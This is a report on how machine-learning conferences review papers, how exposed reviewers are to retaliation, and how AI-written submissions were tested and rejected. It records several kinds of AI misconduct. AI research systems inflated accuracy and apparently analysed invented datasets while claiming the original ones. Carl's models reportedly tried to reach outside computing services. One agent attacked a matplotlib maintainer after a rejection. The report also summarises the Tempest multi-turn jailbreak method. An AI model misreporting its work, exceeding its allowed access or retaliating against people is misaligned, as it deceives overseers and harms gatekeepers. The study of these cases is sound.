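# Peer reviewers and area chairs as gatekeepers of AI-generated research: how exposed they are to retaliation

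## How machine-learning conferences review papers and who can see whose name

In peer review, researchers in a field judge a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. Conferences are the most important venues in machine learning. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) notes that they review full-length papers and that computer scientists typically rank them as high as journals or higher. Three of the largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). All three manage their reviews on a web platform called OpenReview.

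Some papers submitted to these conferences now come largely or wholly from AI systems. An AI system that produces a paper with little or no human work on its content is an automated author, and the person or organisation that runs it is its operator. Conferences reject most submissions, so they will reject some papers by automated authors, and the operators may object. Retaliation is harm, such as a public smear, harassment or a hostile complaint, that someone does or threatens to a gatekeeper because of a decision. A gatekeeper's exposure is how likely a rejected party is to identify them and how much harm that party could then do, and it depends first on who can see whose name.

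### One paper's path through ICLR

Authors submitting to ICLR 2026 register an abstract by 19 September 2025 and upload the full text by 24 September. They enter their names in the submission form but keep them out of the paper, because ICLR desk-rejects any submission that reveals who wrote it, meaning it rejects the paper for breaking a rule without judging the science. Every author needs an OpenReview profile. According to the *OpenReview Documentation*, human authors must represent and submit every paper, and the platform has no author profiles for AI. ICLR also bars language models from authorship. A paper written by an AI system must therefore list a person as its author, and that person takes responsibility for the content.

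OpenReview hides the author field automatically, but the program chairs, who are the conference's publicly named top organisers, can still read it. Reviewers read the abstracts and bid on the papers they would like to judge. Software then assigns three reviewers to each paper. The area chair, a more senior volunteer who handles a set of papers, must add a fourth and may replace all but one of the first three. Area chairs therefore know their reviewers' names but not the authors'. Senior area chairs each oversee about 15 area chairs. ICLR asks them to watch for conflicts of interest because area chairs cannot see the authors' names, which implies that senior area chairs can.

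Reviewers have about three weeks, from 10 October, to write their reports. ICLR asks each of them to list the paper's strong and weak points and to recommend acceptance or rejection, with reasons. Authors may include links to demonstrations or code, and a reviewer who clicks one can lose their anonymity because the website can record who visits it. ICLR warns authors that it may reject a submission if a link tracks visitors, and NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its *Main Track Handbook* that links may log their internet addresses.

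On 11 November ICLR posts the reviews on OpenReview, where anyone can read them. A code stands in place of the reviewer's name: in a dataset of ICLR 2026 papers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, one reviewer appears as "Reviewer_PJDq", under the number of the submission. The authors answer the reviews in public and can revise the paper until 3 December. Any other logged-in user may join in, but only under their own name. (Rao and colleagues describe ICLR as letting outside commenters choose anonymity; the conference's own rules for 2026 do not.)

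After that, the reviewers and area chair discuss the paper privately, without the authors. ICLR encourages area chairs to hold an online meeting about borderline papers, where reviewers presumably learn each other's identities. The area chair then writes a meta-review, a summary that explains the recommendation to accept or reject. Senior area chairs compare these recommendations across their group, and the program chairs decide the difficult cases in early January. Authors receive the decision on 22 January. OpenReview then reveals the authors' names on every submission, including rejected ones, while reviewers and area chairs stay anonymous. Authors who withdraw a paper lose their anonymity immediately.

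ICLR 2026 planned to work this way, but in late November 2025 a fault in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs and cut the discussion short.

NeurIPS follows much the same process, but in 2026 its area chairs write a first meta-review before the authors respond, explaining what would change the decision. The authors can therefore read the area chair's opinion while they can still argue with it, but they don't see the area chair's name.

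The people in these roles are often junior. ICML requires its reviewers to have research experience equivalent to that of a second-year graduate student and at least two papers as a primary author, and it aims to give each of them five or six submissions. Its area chairs must be at the level of a junior professor or above. About 40% of the 2,385 respondents to Rao and colleagues' survey of conference participants were PhD students. Most reviewers are unpaid researchers with their own papers under review in the same round, and some are required to review. ICLR obliges anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers, and nearly every submission must come with a reviewer.

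### What blinding hides

Single-blind and double-blind review both hide reviewers' identities from authors. Double-blind review also hides authors' identities from reviewers. Signed review reveals the reviewer's name, either to the authors alone or to everyone.

Double-blind review adds to single-blind review by also hiding authors' names from reviewers, for the authors' benefit. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) withholds authors' names because single-blind reviewing may bias the outcome. This gives reviewers little direct protection from retaliation, since both systems hide reviewers' names from authors. It may affect their risk indirectly if reviewers write differently when they know whom they are judging.

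Blinding also has limits by design. The *Reviewer Guidelines* of the International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks (ICANN) explain that program chairs know the authors' identities, which helps to avoid accidental conflicts of interest. Somebody has to know both the authors' and the reviewers' identities to keep a paper away from its author's supervisor or business partner. The names are therefore always stored somewhere, and anonymity depends on access controls as well as good conduct.

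### What each conference publishes about rejected papers

Blinding is separate from openness, which is how much of the review process the public can read. Rao and colleagues distinguish three models, and reviewers remain anonymous to authors and the public in all of them.

| Model | Conferences | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | ICML before 2025 | The final paper only | Nothing |
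| Partially open | NeurIPS; ICML since 2025 | The paper, its reviews and the discussion | Nothing, unless the authors choose publication |
| Fully open | ICLR | The paper, its reviews and the discussion | The paper, its reviews and the discussion, with the authors' names |

ICML announced public reviews for accepted papers as new in 2025, and for 2026 it added the version of each accepted paper that the reviewers originally saw. At NeurIPS, authors whose paper is rejected have two weeks after the decision to make it public under their own names, and OpenReview then marks it as rejected. ICLR is keeping its fully open model for the current round, the 2027 conference. It took submissions until 16 September 2026 and plans to announce decisions on 9 December.

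These differences affect the risk of retaliation in two ways. First, a rejection at ICLR stays public with the author's name on it, which raises the stakes for anyone who cares how that record looks. In Rao and colleagues' survey, 71.9% of respondents thought that releasing rejected manuscripts could deter the submission of low-quality AI-written papers, but the publicity could also give an operator more reason for a grievance. Second, rejected authors can copy or study their own reviews under every review model, but under the fully open model anyone can.

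### Gatekeepers whose names are public

Some gatekeepers, such as program chairs, are not anonymous and announce policy in their own names. On ICML's blog, four program chairs signed the post on changes to peer review in 2026, and Su and Su signed *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* as the conference's integrity chair and associate integrity chair. Program chairs make the final decisions, so a rejected author who wants somebody to blame can always find them, although a program chair may never have read the paper.

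Workshop organisers are in a similar position but handle far fewer papers. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a main conference, usually without formal proceedings. Its organisers normally choose the programme and list their names on its website, so it is much easier to connect a particular rejection to a named person than at a conference with thousands of decisions.

The journal TMLR hides reviewers' names from authors and publishes the reviews anonymously, but it shows authors who is handling their paper. Its action editors do a job that resembles an area chair's, but they are also responsible for the acceptance decision. TMLR reminds them that authors already know their identity at the first check, when they can still desk-reject the submission. (In another copy of the same guide, the disclosure comes slightly later, when the submission becomes public.) Authors may recommend an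 action editor when they submit, and in its *Contact Information* TMLR tells them to send questions about a paper's progress to its action editor through OpenReview. Rejected authors therefore know who made the decision at TMLR but not at ICLR, where area chairs do much the same work.

Being publicly known as a reviewer is a much weaker form of disclosure. ICLR permanently lists its top reviewers on its website to thank them. The list shows that a person reviewed for the conference, but not which papers they reviewed.

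### How many people and decisions are involved

ICLR (2026), in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers. That works out at 4.2 reviews per reviewer and 3.9 per submission. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the papers and the organisers desk-rejected 779. Of the 13,763 that received a decision, ICLR accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408. (These subtotals add up to 59 more than the number of valid submissions.)

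ICLR reports that it accepted 27.4% of all valid submissions. Among papers that stayed in until a decision, the rate was 38.9%. ICLR's wording implies that all 76,139 reviews were of papers with decisions. That would mean 5.5 reviews per paper, well above the three or four it asks for, so the total must include reviews of papers that were later withdrawn.

The number of rejections matters more for reviewers' exposure to retaliation than the acceptance rate does. At about four reviews per paper, 8,408 rejections involve some 33,600 pairings of a reviewer with a rejected paper, or nearly two per reviewer in a single round. This rough figure includes reviewers who argued for acceptance, but it shows that reviewers routinely take part in rejections. There would be many opportunities for retaliation even if only a tiny fraction of rejected parties ever retaliated.

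### Four questions for judging exposure

A rejected party can name a program chair, a workshop organiser or a TMLR action editor from the start. Conference reviewers and area chairs should stay anonymous, so their exposure to retaliation depends on whether something reveals their identity, such as a leak, a link that tracks visitors, a recognisable writing style or an indiscreet colleague.

Retaliation also depends on motive and means. A paper that ICLR rejects can go to another venue, so its authors usually face delay and disappointment. A company that advertises its system by the papers it gets accepted could lose more. Retaliating takes money and time, but automation may reduce both, since software that can write a research paper can also write complaints or search the web for a reviewer's past work. The ability to retaliate and the intent to do so need separate proof.

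To do much damage, an attack also has to reach people who matter to the gatekeeper, such as a supervisor, an employer or a hiring committee. OpenReview makes these people easier to find once the gatekeeper's name is known, because NeurIPS requires reviewers to keep their affiliations up to date there, and the education and career section of the profile is public. A PhD student about to look for a job probably has more to fear from a false accusation than a professor with a permanent post, even if the professor is better known.

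Finally, conferences can punish attackers who want to publish with them again, by rejecting their other papers or banning them. They have very little power over a stranger who never submitted anything. An AI system has no career or reputation to threaten, so when the author is automated, punishment depends on reaching the operator. The rule that a human must submit each paper gives the conference a person to hold responsible, provided that the name is genuine and the attack can be traced to that person.

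## AI-written papers sent to human reviewers in 2025: The AI Scientist, Carl and Zochi

In 2025 three companies sent AI-written papers through ordinary peer review. Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, helped build a system called The AI Scientist. Autoscience Institute built Carl, and Intology built Zochi. Each company got at least one paper past human reviewers and publicised the result. The companies differed in how much work people did on the papers and in what they told the reviewers.

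### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes The AI Scientist. Scientific American notes that the system runs on existing language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the team's contribution is the pipeline connecting them. An early version from 2024 starts from code that a person supplies. Sakana tested the later version, which writes its own code, on human reviewers.

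A person gives the system a broad topic. A language model then writes research proposals that resemble paper abstracts, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops any idea too close to earlier work.

The system runs experiments in four stages. It gets a basic version of the idea working, tunes the settings, carries out the main experiments, and then removes or changes parts of the method to find out which ones matter. Within each stage it keeps a branching tree of attempts, each made up of a program and its plan, results and plots. If the program crashes, or if a model that can process images detects problems in the plots, the system marks the attempt as buggy. It then chooses several attempts to build on at once, sometimes repairing a buggy one and otherwise extending the most promising of those that worked.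 At the end of each stage, a language model selects the best attempt as the starting point for the next.

To write the paper, the system combines the results into figures and drafts the text in a standard conference format. It searches for related work in up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for each citation it adds. The draft then goes through several rounds of automatic correction.

In the last step, which imitates a conference, a program called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of the paper under the NeurIPS guidelines, and a language model acting as area chair combines them into a decision. Lu and colleagues checked this program against real ICLR decisions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 69%. Human reviewers scored 66% in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers.

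The totals are similar, but the Automated Reviewer and human reviewers tended to make opposite errors. The Automated Reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while human reviewers wrongly accepted 17%. Human reviewers wrongly rejected 52% of good papers, compared with 17% for the Automated Reviewer. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different papers, but a system that relies on this reviewer will probably overrate its own work.

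The 2024 version of The AI Scientist produced papers at an average cost of about $10–15 each, according to the supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). The cost varied widely by model. In one set of runs, DeepSeek Coder produced 28 papers for about $10 in total, while GPT-4o produced 16 for about $300. A few dollars is less than an hour of a reviewer's time would cost if reviewers were paid. DW reports that an independent team compared the 2024 system's work to that of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". A run of the later version takes from several hours to over 15, depending on the problem.

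### The workshop test

Sakana and its university partners submitted three papers to a single venue, the ICLR 2025 workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". The workshop covers the limits of deep learning and welcomes negative results, meaning reports of ideas that did not work.

Nobody edited the papers, but people chose them. At each stage the team kept the most promising output and discarded the rest, as the supplement records:

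| Paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Drafts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (pool shared with label noise) | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | 25 (pool shared with compositional regularisation) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The team checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and implemented the idea, and whether the paper was correctly formatted. For the pest-detection paper, people also chose real-world datasets and steered the system towards practical subjects such as agriculture.

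Lu and colleagues argue that this selection does not weaken the result, because the same three papers would have existed without it, among many worse ones. That is a fair point about what the system can write, but the selection makes a large difference to reviewers. Sakana's staff and partners sorted through 37 drafts to find three, and an operator who skipped that work would leave it to the conference.

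Before the test, the team got permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers. An ethics board at the University of British Columbia also approved it as research on human participants, with the reviewers as the participants. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the reviewers knew that 3 of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. The technical report *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) adds that they could decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated. Sakana and the organisers settled on three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers.

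The paper on compositional regularisation received scores of 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6, an average of 6.33. It tested whether penalising large changes in a neural network's internal state from one step to the next would help the network combine things it had already learned. The method did not help on simple arithmetic problems and sometimes made the results worse. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance.

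The average placed the successful paper in the top 45% of submissions, or roughly nineteenth out of 43, well within the 70% that the workshop accepted. The main ICLR conference accepted 32% that year. Sakana's researchers reviewed all three papers by the main conference's standard and concluded that none met it. They also found mistakes that a specialist would notice, such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 author instead of the two who introduced it in 1997. In 2025 Sakana thought all three papers might be good enough for a workshop, but by the time of the *Nature* paper the team judged that only one was.

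The workshop never formally accepted the paper. Sakana had agreed before submission to withdraw all three papers after the reviews, whatever their scores, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-written papers belong in the scientific record. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, where they could have overruled the reviewers, but told the team they would very likely have accepted the paper.

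The agreement also kept all three papers off OpenReview's public site, so the two low-scoring ones did not leave the public record they would have left at the main conference. Because the company had permission to run the test and faced no public rejection, it had very little reason to resent an unfavourable review.

### Carl and Zochi

Autoscience announced Carl in early March 2025. AI News (2025) reported that Carl's papers had passed double-blind review in ICLR's Tiny Papers track with "minimal human involvement". Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, reported that three of Carl's four submissions were accepted.

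Sakana disputes how much this proves. It points out that people wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers, polished the language and edited the citations. It also says that the reviewers on average recommended rejection, and that the Tiny Papers track accepted the papers anyway because it aims to be inclusive. Sakana is a competitor, but these details come from Autoscience's technical report and the reviews it published. Autoscience has replied that Carl's papers had a higher acceptance rate than The AI Scientist's and went through meta-review, and that Sakana had chosen a niche workshop for negative results.

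In April 2025 Autoscience announced that an ICLR workshop had accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl. The paper examines whether a language model's earliest internal signals can be used to predict that it will refuse a request, and reports 93.1% accuracy. Autoscience says people changed only the citations and formatting.

Intology announced that its system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a more selective venue, the main proceedings of ACL 2025, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. ACL (2025) reported more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 acceptances at the main conference, a rate of about 20%. Another 1,392 papers went into a separate collection called Findings. Intology says the paper's meta-review score of 4 placed it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

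The paper presents Tempest, a method of getting language models to break their safety rules over a conversation. Tempest tries several lines of conversation at once and builds on any reply in which the model partly complies. Intology reports that Tempest succeeded on 97% of attempts against GPT-4. The company gave Zochi only the general subject, and says that Zochi chose the approach, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People made the figures, corrected minor errors and checked all the results and code before submission. They also wrote the rebuttal to the reviewers.

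*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* credits Zochi with less autonomy, describing it as a collaboration in which people steered the experiments. The two accounts may concern different versions, since Intology says the version behind its ACL paper was much more independent than the one behind its earlier ICLR workshop papers. Neither Carl nor Zochi is openly available, so outsiders cannot easily check how much human help either received.

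### What the reviewers knew

Sakana's reviewers knew about the test and could avoid it. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that Carl's reviewers did not know an AI system had produced the papers they reviewed. Neither Undark nor Buntz mentions Autoscience making an arrangement with the workshop organisers like Sakana's.

Zochi's case is less clear. In its announcement, Intology describes its internal checks and its exchange with the reviewers in some detail, but does not mention telling them or ACL's organisers that an AI system had written the paper. The company listed its human researchers as the authors, so even if reviewers had been able to see the author list, they would have noticed nothing unusual. Intology recommends naming AI systems only in the acknowledgements and argues that people should judge a contribution by its substance rather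 than its source.

Reviewers who were not told that a paper was AI-written have reason to complain. They volunteer their time to help other researchers and to decide what the field should read. A company that sends them an AI system's work without saying so also gets a free product test and can use an acceptance as advertising. Some reviewers might have gladly helped, but they had no chance to refuse.

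The companies' public statements address part of this complaint. Intology says it submitted only one paper, which it considered valuable enough to publish, to avoid overwhelming the review process. Autoscience's chief executive, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that peer review builds credibility for the company's systems and that the work "also contributes to the scientific community". These reasons for submitting the papers would apply equally if the companies had told the reviewers.

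Sakana obtained consent, but its unpaid reviewers assessed papers that the workshop could never publish, so their work served only the experiment. Zochi's reviewers helped to select a paper that ACL did publish, which is what they had volunteered to do. Asking permission matters because it lets reviewers decide whether an experiment is worth their time.

Telling reviewers exactly which papers are AI-written could bias their judgement. As a compromise, Sakana announced that such papers were in the pool without identifying them. Conferences have since moved towards disclosure, and ICLR 2027 requires every submission to include a section on AI use. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) sampled 160 of those submissions at random and excluded 10 whose sections were too short for its experiment. Apparently none of the remaining 150 was declared to be wholly AI-written.

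### How good automated research is now

Lu and colleagues found that The AI Scientist's papers improved steadily as newer language models replaced older ones. However, they scored the papers with their own Automated Reviewer, which relies on what a paper reports about its experiments. Undark describes tests by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues that examined more than the written paper.

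Shah's group put errors into a dataset so that perfect results were impossible, then tested The AI Scientist-v2 and another research system, Agent Laboratory, on it. The AI Scientist-v2 still reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%. Both systems seem to have sometimes invented a dataset, analyzed that instead, and stated in the paper that they had used the original. Shah wants journals and conferences to inspect the code and logs of AI-run research, because a reviewer who sees only the finished paper has little chance of catching this. His group has also developed an algorithm to flag such problems, including selective reporting of good results.

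The most detailed evidence on newer systems comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which used the research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. An AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of credit for using the model, separate credit for computing hardware and full access to the web. A researcher from each original team then graded the result as if reviewing for a top conference.

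Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human teams. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the ambitious ideas within the first ten hours. They then presented weak negative results as findings. The graders also found the writing very hard to follow. Both papers ran past the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have desk-rejected them before review. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

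They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, an improvement on what Shah's group saw in older systems. The agents tended to drop attractive claims that the evidence contradicted.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, had spent months on the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. They also belonged to the group that published the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and have released the reviews and survey responses, but say the quality was poor enough to leave little doubt. They add that AI agents already beat human experts on some research tasks that a computer can score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. A conference may therefore receive strong AI-run work on such tasks and weak work on open questions in the same year.

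Money did not solve the problem in this experiment. Each agent spent a little over $1,000, about a third to two fifths of its credit and many times the cost of a paper by The AI Scientist's 2024 version. As systems become cheaper and more capable, reviewers will probably see more papers that look competent but still deserve rejection.

### What the companies stood to gain and lose

All three companies had a lot to gain from an acceptance, and each claimed a first. Autoscience called Carl the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research. Sakana AI claimed the first fully AI-generated paper to pass the same review as human work, and later described its workshop test as "The 'Turing Test' of Science". Intology called Zochi the first AI system to independently pass review at a top-ranked conference, and its announcement included a sign-up form for a trial version.

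Autoscience raised $14 million from investors in March 2026. *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* (Buntz, 2026) opens with the company's claim about peer review, but this does not show that Carl's acceptances persuaded anyone to invest.

Rejection did the companies much less harm. Reviewers turned down two of Sakana's three papers and one of Carl's four, and both companies still had acceptances to announce. As Kirgis and colleagues observe, a developer can submit many papers to blind review and report the acceptances without mentioning the rejections. A rejection could hurt a company if the delay let a rival claim a first, and a public rejection might embarrass it. Even then, the company could easily submit elsewhere, whereas attacking a reviewer would endanger its relations with the conferences whose approval it wants.

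This reasoning applies more to companies that put their names on their systems and hope to sell them than to an anonymous operator with no product.

The systems had no means of responding to a rejection. The AI Scientist's pipeline ends with its own automated review, and the workshop had no exchange between authors and reviewers, so the human reviews did not affect what the system did. People at Intology dealt with Zochi's reviewers. Cowan said that Autoscience's models often try to connect to outside computing services or collect their own data, and that the company had blocked Carl from doing so in these experiments. None of the three companies describes a function for identifying reviewers, contacting them or publishing anything about them.

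More recent research agents have fewer restrictions. Those that Kirgis and colleagues tested could use a browser and an email account, which they needed to collect reviews from outside AI reviewing tools. When those reviews were bad, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. One draft contained a 40-line passage arguing with hypothetical reviewers. This mild behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a final rejection by a person, because the critics were software and the agents' task was to improve the paper. The agent that attacked a maintainer of the software library matplotlib did so after a human gatekeeper rejected its work.

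## How ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2026 rejected machine-written papers

Sakana AI agreed on the terms of its 2025 test with a single workshop. In 2026, the big conferences needed rules for thousands of authors who used AI in different ways. ICLR allowed AI-written papers as long as the authors disclosed their use of AI and took responsibility for the result. NeurIPS banned AI-written text in one of its tracks and used detection software to enforce the ban.

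Neither conference says how many of the papers it rejected came from automated authors. Both checked the text and references for signs of AI, which can also appear when a researcher does all the work but has a chatbot write it up. So most of the people whose papers were rejected this way are probably ordinary researchers, not operators of systems like The AI Scientist.

### ICLR's disclosure rule

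ICLR set out two rules in *Policies on Large Language Model Usage at ICLR 2026*. Authors had to disclose any use of a language model in the paper and in the submission form, and they were responsible for everything the paper contained. ICLR took both rules from its Code of Ethics, which already required authors to credit every contribution and forbade false claims. It could therefore desk-reject a paper for a falsehood introduced by a chatbot, just as it could for one made up by the author.

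In November 2025, authors and reviewers complained publicly about papers and reviews that seemed to be AI-generated. ICLR responded that it would desk-reject papers whose authors had used AI extensively without disclosing it. Detection software would flag suspicious papers for the area chairs to examine. Because detectors make mistakes, ICLR promised to act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference.

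### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist. To find such citations, ICLR used a program that looked up each submission's references in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The program raised many false alarms, for example by flagging real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English.

Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. If they confirmed that a reference was invented, ICLR desk-rejected the paper, but its authors could appeal.

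ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers for all causes, about 4% of valid submissions. It does not give a separate count for invented references, saying only that they partly explain why the rate was higher than in past years. ICLR's 2027 organisers wrote in a later post that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author among the reviewers, and that the conference desk-rejected a quarter of those. That would be about 980 papers, more than the reported total, so the two posts must count differently.

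An invented reference is good evidence because both sides can check it. An author who thinks the chairs are wrong only has to produce the cited work. An invented reference does not prove that AI wrote the paper, since the author may have used a chatbot only for the bibliography.

ACL applied the same test much later in the process. While preparing its 2026 proceedings, it found over 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work. Program chairs and senior area chairs confirmed the software's findings by hand, and ACL rejected the papers whether a person or a model had invented the references. It acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. After a meeting with the association's executive, it added that authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

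Ordinary review often misses these references. *Machine learning research is not serious research*, by the statistics blogger Jessica, cites an independent analysis that found them in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. She describes a debate among computer scientists about whether a conference should retract such papers or let the authors correct them.

### Pangram's estimates for ICLR 2026

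The best-known estimates of how much AI text ICLR received come from Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) recounts that Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews he received. He asked on social media for an analysis and offered a bounty, and Pangram took up the offer.

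Pangram converted the papers to plain text, divided them into segments and ran its detector on each segment (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). A paper's score is the percentage of its segments that the detector classified as AI-generated. For the reviews, Pangram used a newer model, EditLens, which sorts texts into five categories from fully human-written to fully AI-generated.

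EditLens classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. The papers contained less AI text. Pangram judged 61% of them to be mostly human-written and found that 9% were more than half AI text. It scanned 19,490 papers and classified 1% as fully AI-generated, according to daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, which summarizes a report in *Nature*. ICLR had already removed some AI-generated papers before Pangram downloaded the rest, so the true shares of AI-written papers were probably a little higher.

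Pangram reports that when it ran EditLens on reviews from 2022, the model did not label any human-written review as fully AI-generated. The company puts its false positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly labeled as AI, at 1 in 10,000 for documents in general and 1 in 100,000 for scientific papers. Pangram has a commercial interest in these figures, and Emi's article ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection.

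An independent test supports part of this claim. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took reviews that people had written by 2017 and had language models polish them or write new ones for the same papers. Pangram recognised 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and did not flag any that were fully human. But it labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated, although a person had written them and the model had only improved the language. (The human reviews may have been in Pangram's training data, which would make its results look better than they are.)

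This error matters because ICLR allowed reviewers to polish their reviews with AI. Saha and colleagues think the 21% estimate may be too high because it probably includes reviews that people partly wrote. But polishing alone cannot explain much of the estimate. If every reviewer had written their own review and used AI only to polish it, an error rate of 3.1% would have produced an estimate of about 3%.

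Other kinds of mixed authorship could account for more. Some reviewers may have noted their main points and asked a model to expand them. Others may have uploaded the paper along with their draft, which can lead the model to add new content. Saha and colleagues found that uploading the paper makes an AI label significantly more likely.

### NeurIPS rejects papers on a detector's score

NeurIPS went further and used Pangram's software to reject papers, but only in its Position Paper Track. Position papers argue for a point of view instead of reporting new results. The main track has a different AI policy.

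The track's organisers explained their decision on 2 June 2026, in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*. NeurIPS let authors use AI in their research but required people to write the paper, with AI limited to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. The organisers argue that AI-generated prose can differ from what its authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to check it.

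Pangram divides a paper into passages called windows, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, not the percentage of words that AI wrote.

With the usual windows of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the 969 submissions scored 100%. The organisers worried that a few AI-written sentences could cause Pangram to flag a long window, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. Only 2.2% of papers then scored 100%, and 12.7% scored at least 90%. They set these thresholds:

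| Pangram score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Desk rejection without appeal |
| 80% or more | An author submitted several single-author papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper desk-rejected | 79 | Desk rejection without appeal |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 | Desk rejection without appeal |
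| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Desk rejection unless the authors proved compliance by 15 June |

NeurIPS therefore rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, without appeal "under standard circumstances". For 77 of them, it listed only the detector's score as grounds. For the other 101, it combined a score with something the authors had declared or submitted. Some of these additional grounds are weak evidence that AI wrote a particular paper, since a person can write several papers alone without using AI for any of them.

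The share of papers rejected was not unusual for this track. In 2025 NeurIPS desk-rejected 140 of the track's 657 submissions, or 21%, for failing to meet the criteria in the call for papers. In 2026 the reason given was instead that authors had broken a rule they had promised to follow.

The 123 authors or teams who could appeal had less than two weeks to gather evidence. NeurIPS asked for a link to an online copy of the paper that included its version history. Authors had to identify the version from before they used AI, the version from just after AI's largest edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. NeurIPS would consider equivalent evidence, but an honest author who had kept no drafts would have struggled to provide any.

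### How far to trust the NeurIPS decisions

The organisers tested Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT was released. No paper scored 50% or more. Zero in 159 is still statistically compatible with an error rate of almost 2%, but Pangram's other tests suggest that the true rate is much lower.

They also took ten 100-word passages from those papers and had a language model edit or rewrite them in 12 ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of those they considered permissible. Ten passages are too few to rule out occasional mistakes. If Pangram wrongly flagged 3% of copy-edited passages, a test of ten would show no errors about three times in four.

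Saha and colleagues discuss whether their results cast doubt on the rejections. The reviews they tested were about 350 words long, so their 3% error rate applies to a single window, not a whole paper. A 6,000-word paper has about 60 windows of 100 words. If each window had an independent 3% chance of being wrongly flagged, Pangram would flag about two, and the chance of it flagging half would be negligible.

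But the errors may not be independent, because someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could write 60 windows that all look suspicious for the same reason. Saha and colleagues have no evidence either way and warn against applying their figure to full papers. They conclude that their findings do not necessarily contradict the NeurIPS decisions.

The rejections most open to objection are those of the 22 papers that scored 50% or more and whose authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. Although a high score together with a denial may indicate dishonesty, an author who truthfully denied using AI faced a lower threshold than one who admitted it, and could not appeal if the detector was wrong. An author who declared AI use and scored 85% could submit evidence.

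NeurIPS admits that it often cannot distinguish authors who use AI responsibly from those who break the rule. It argues that the research community should not bear the burden of making finer distinctions, and that authors who use AI heavily should keep records. This is reasonable for authors who knew they would need records, but others may not have known, since the organisers call the version-history requirement "a new approach".

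### ICML 2026 and the rules for ICLR 2027

ICML 2026 rejected papers because of how their authors had reviewed other people's work. ICML's *LLM Policy* had two sets of rules for reviewers. Policy A banned language models completely and applied only to reviewers who had agreed to it. Policy B let reviewers use language models to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

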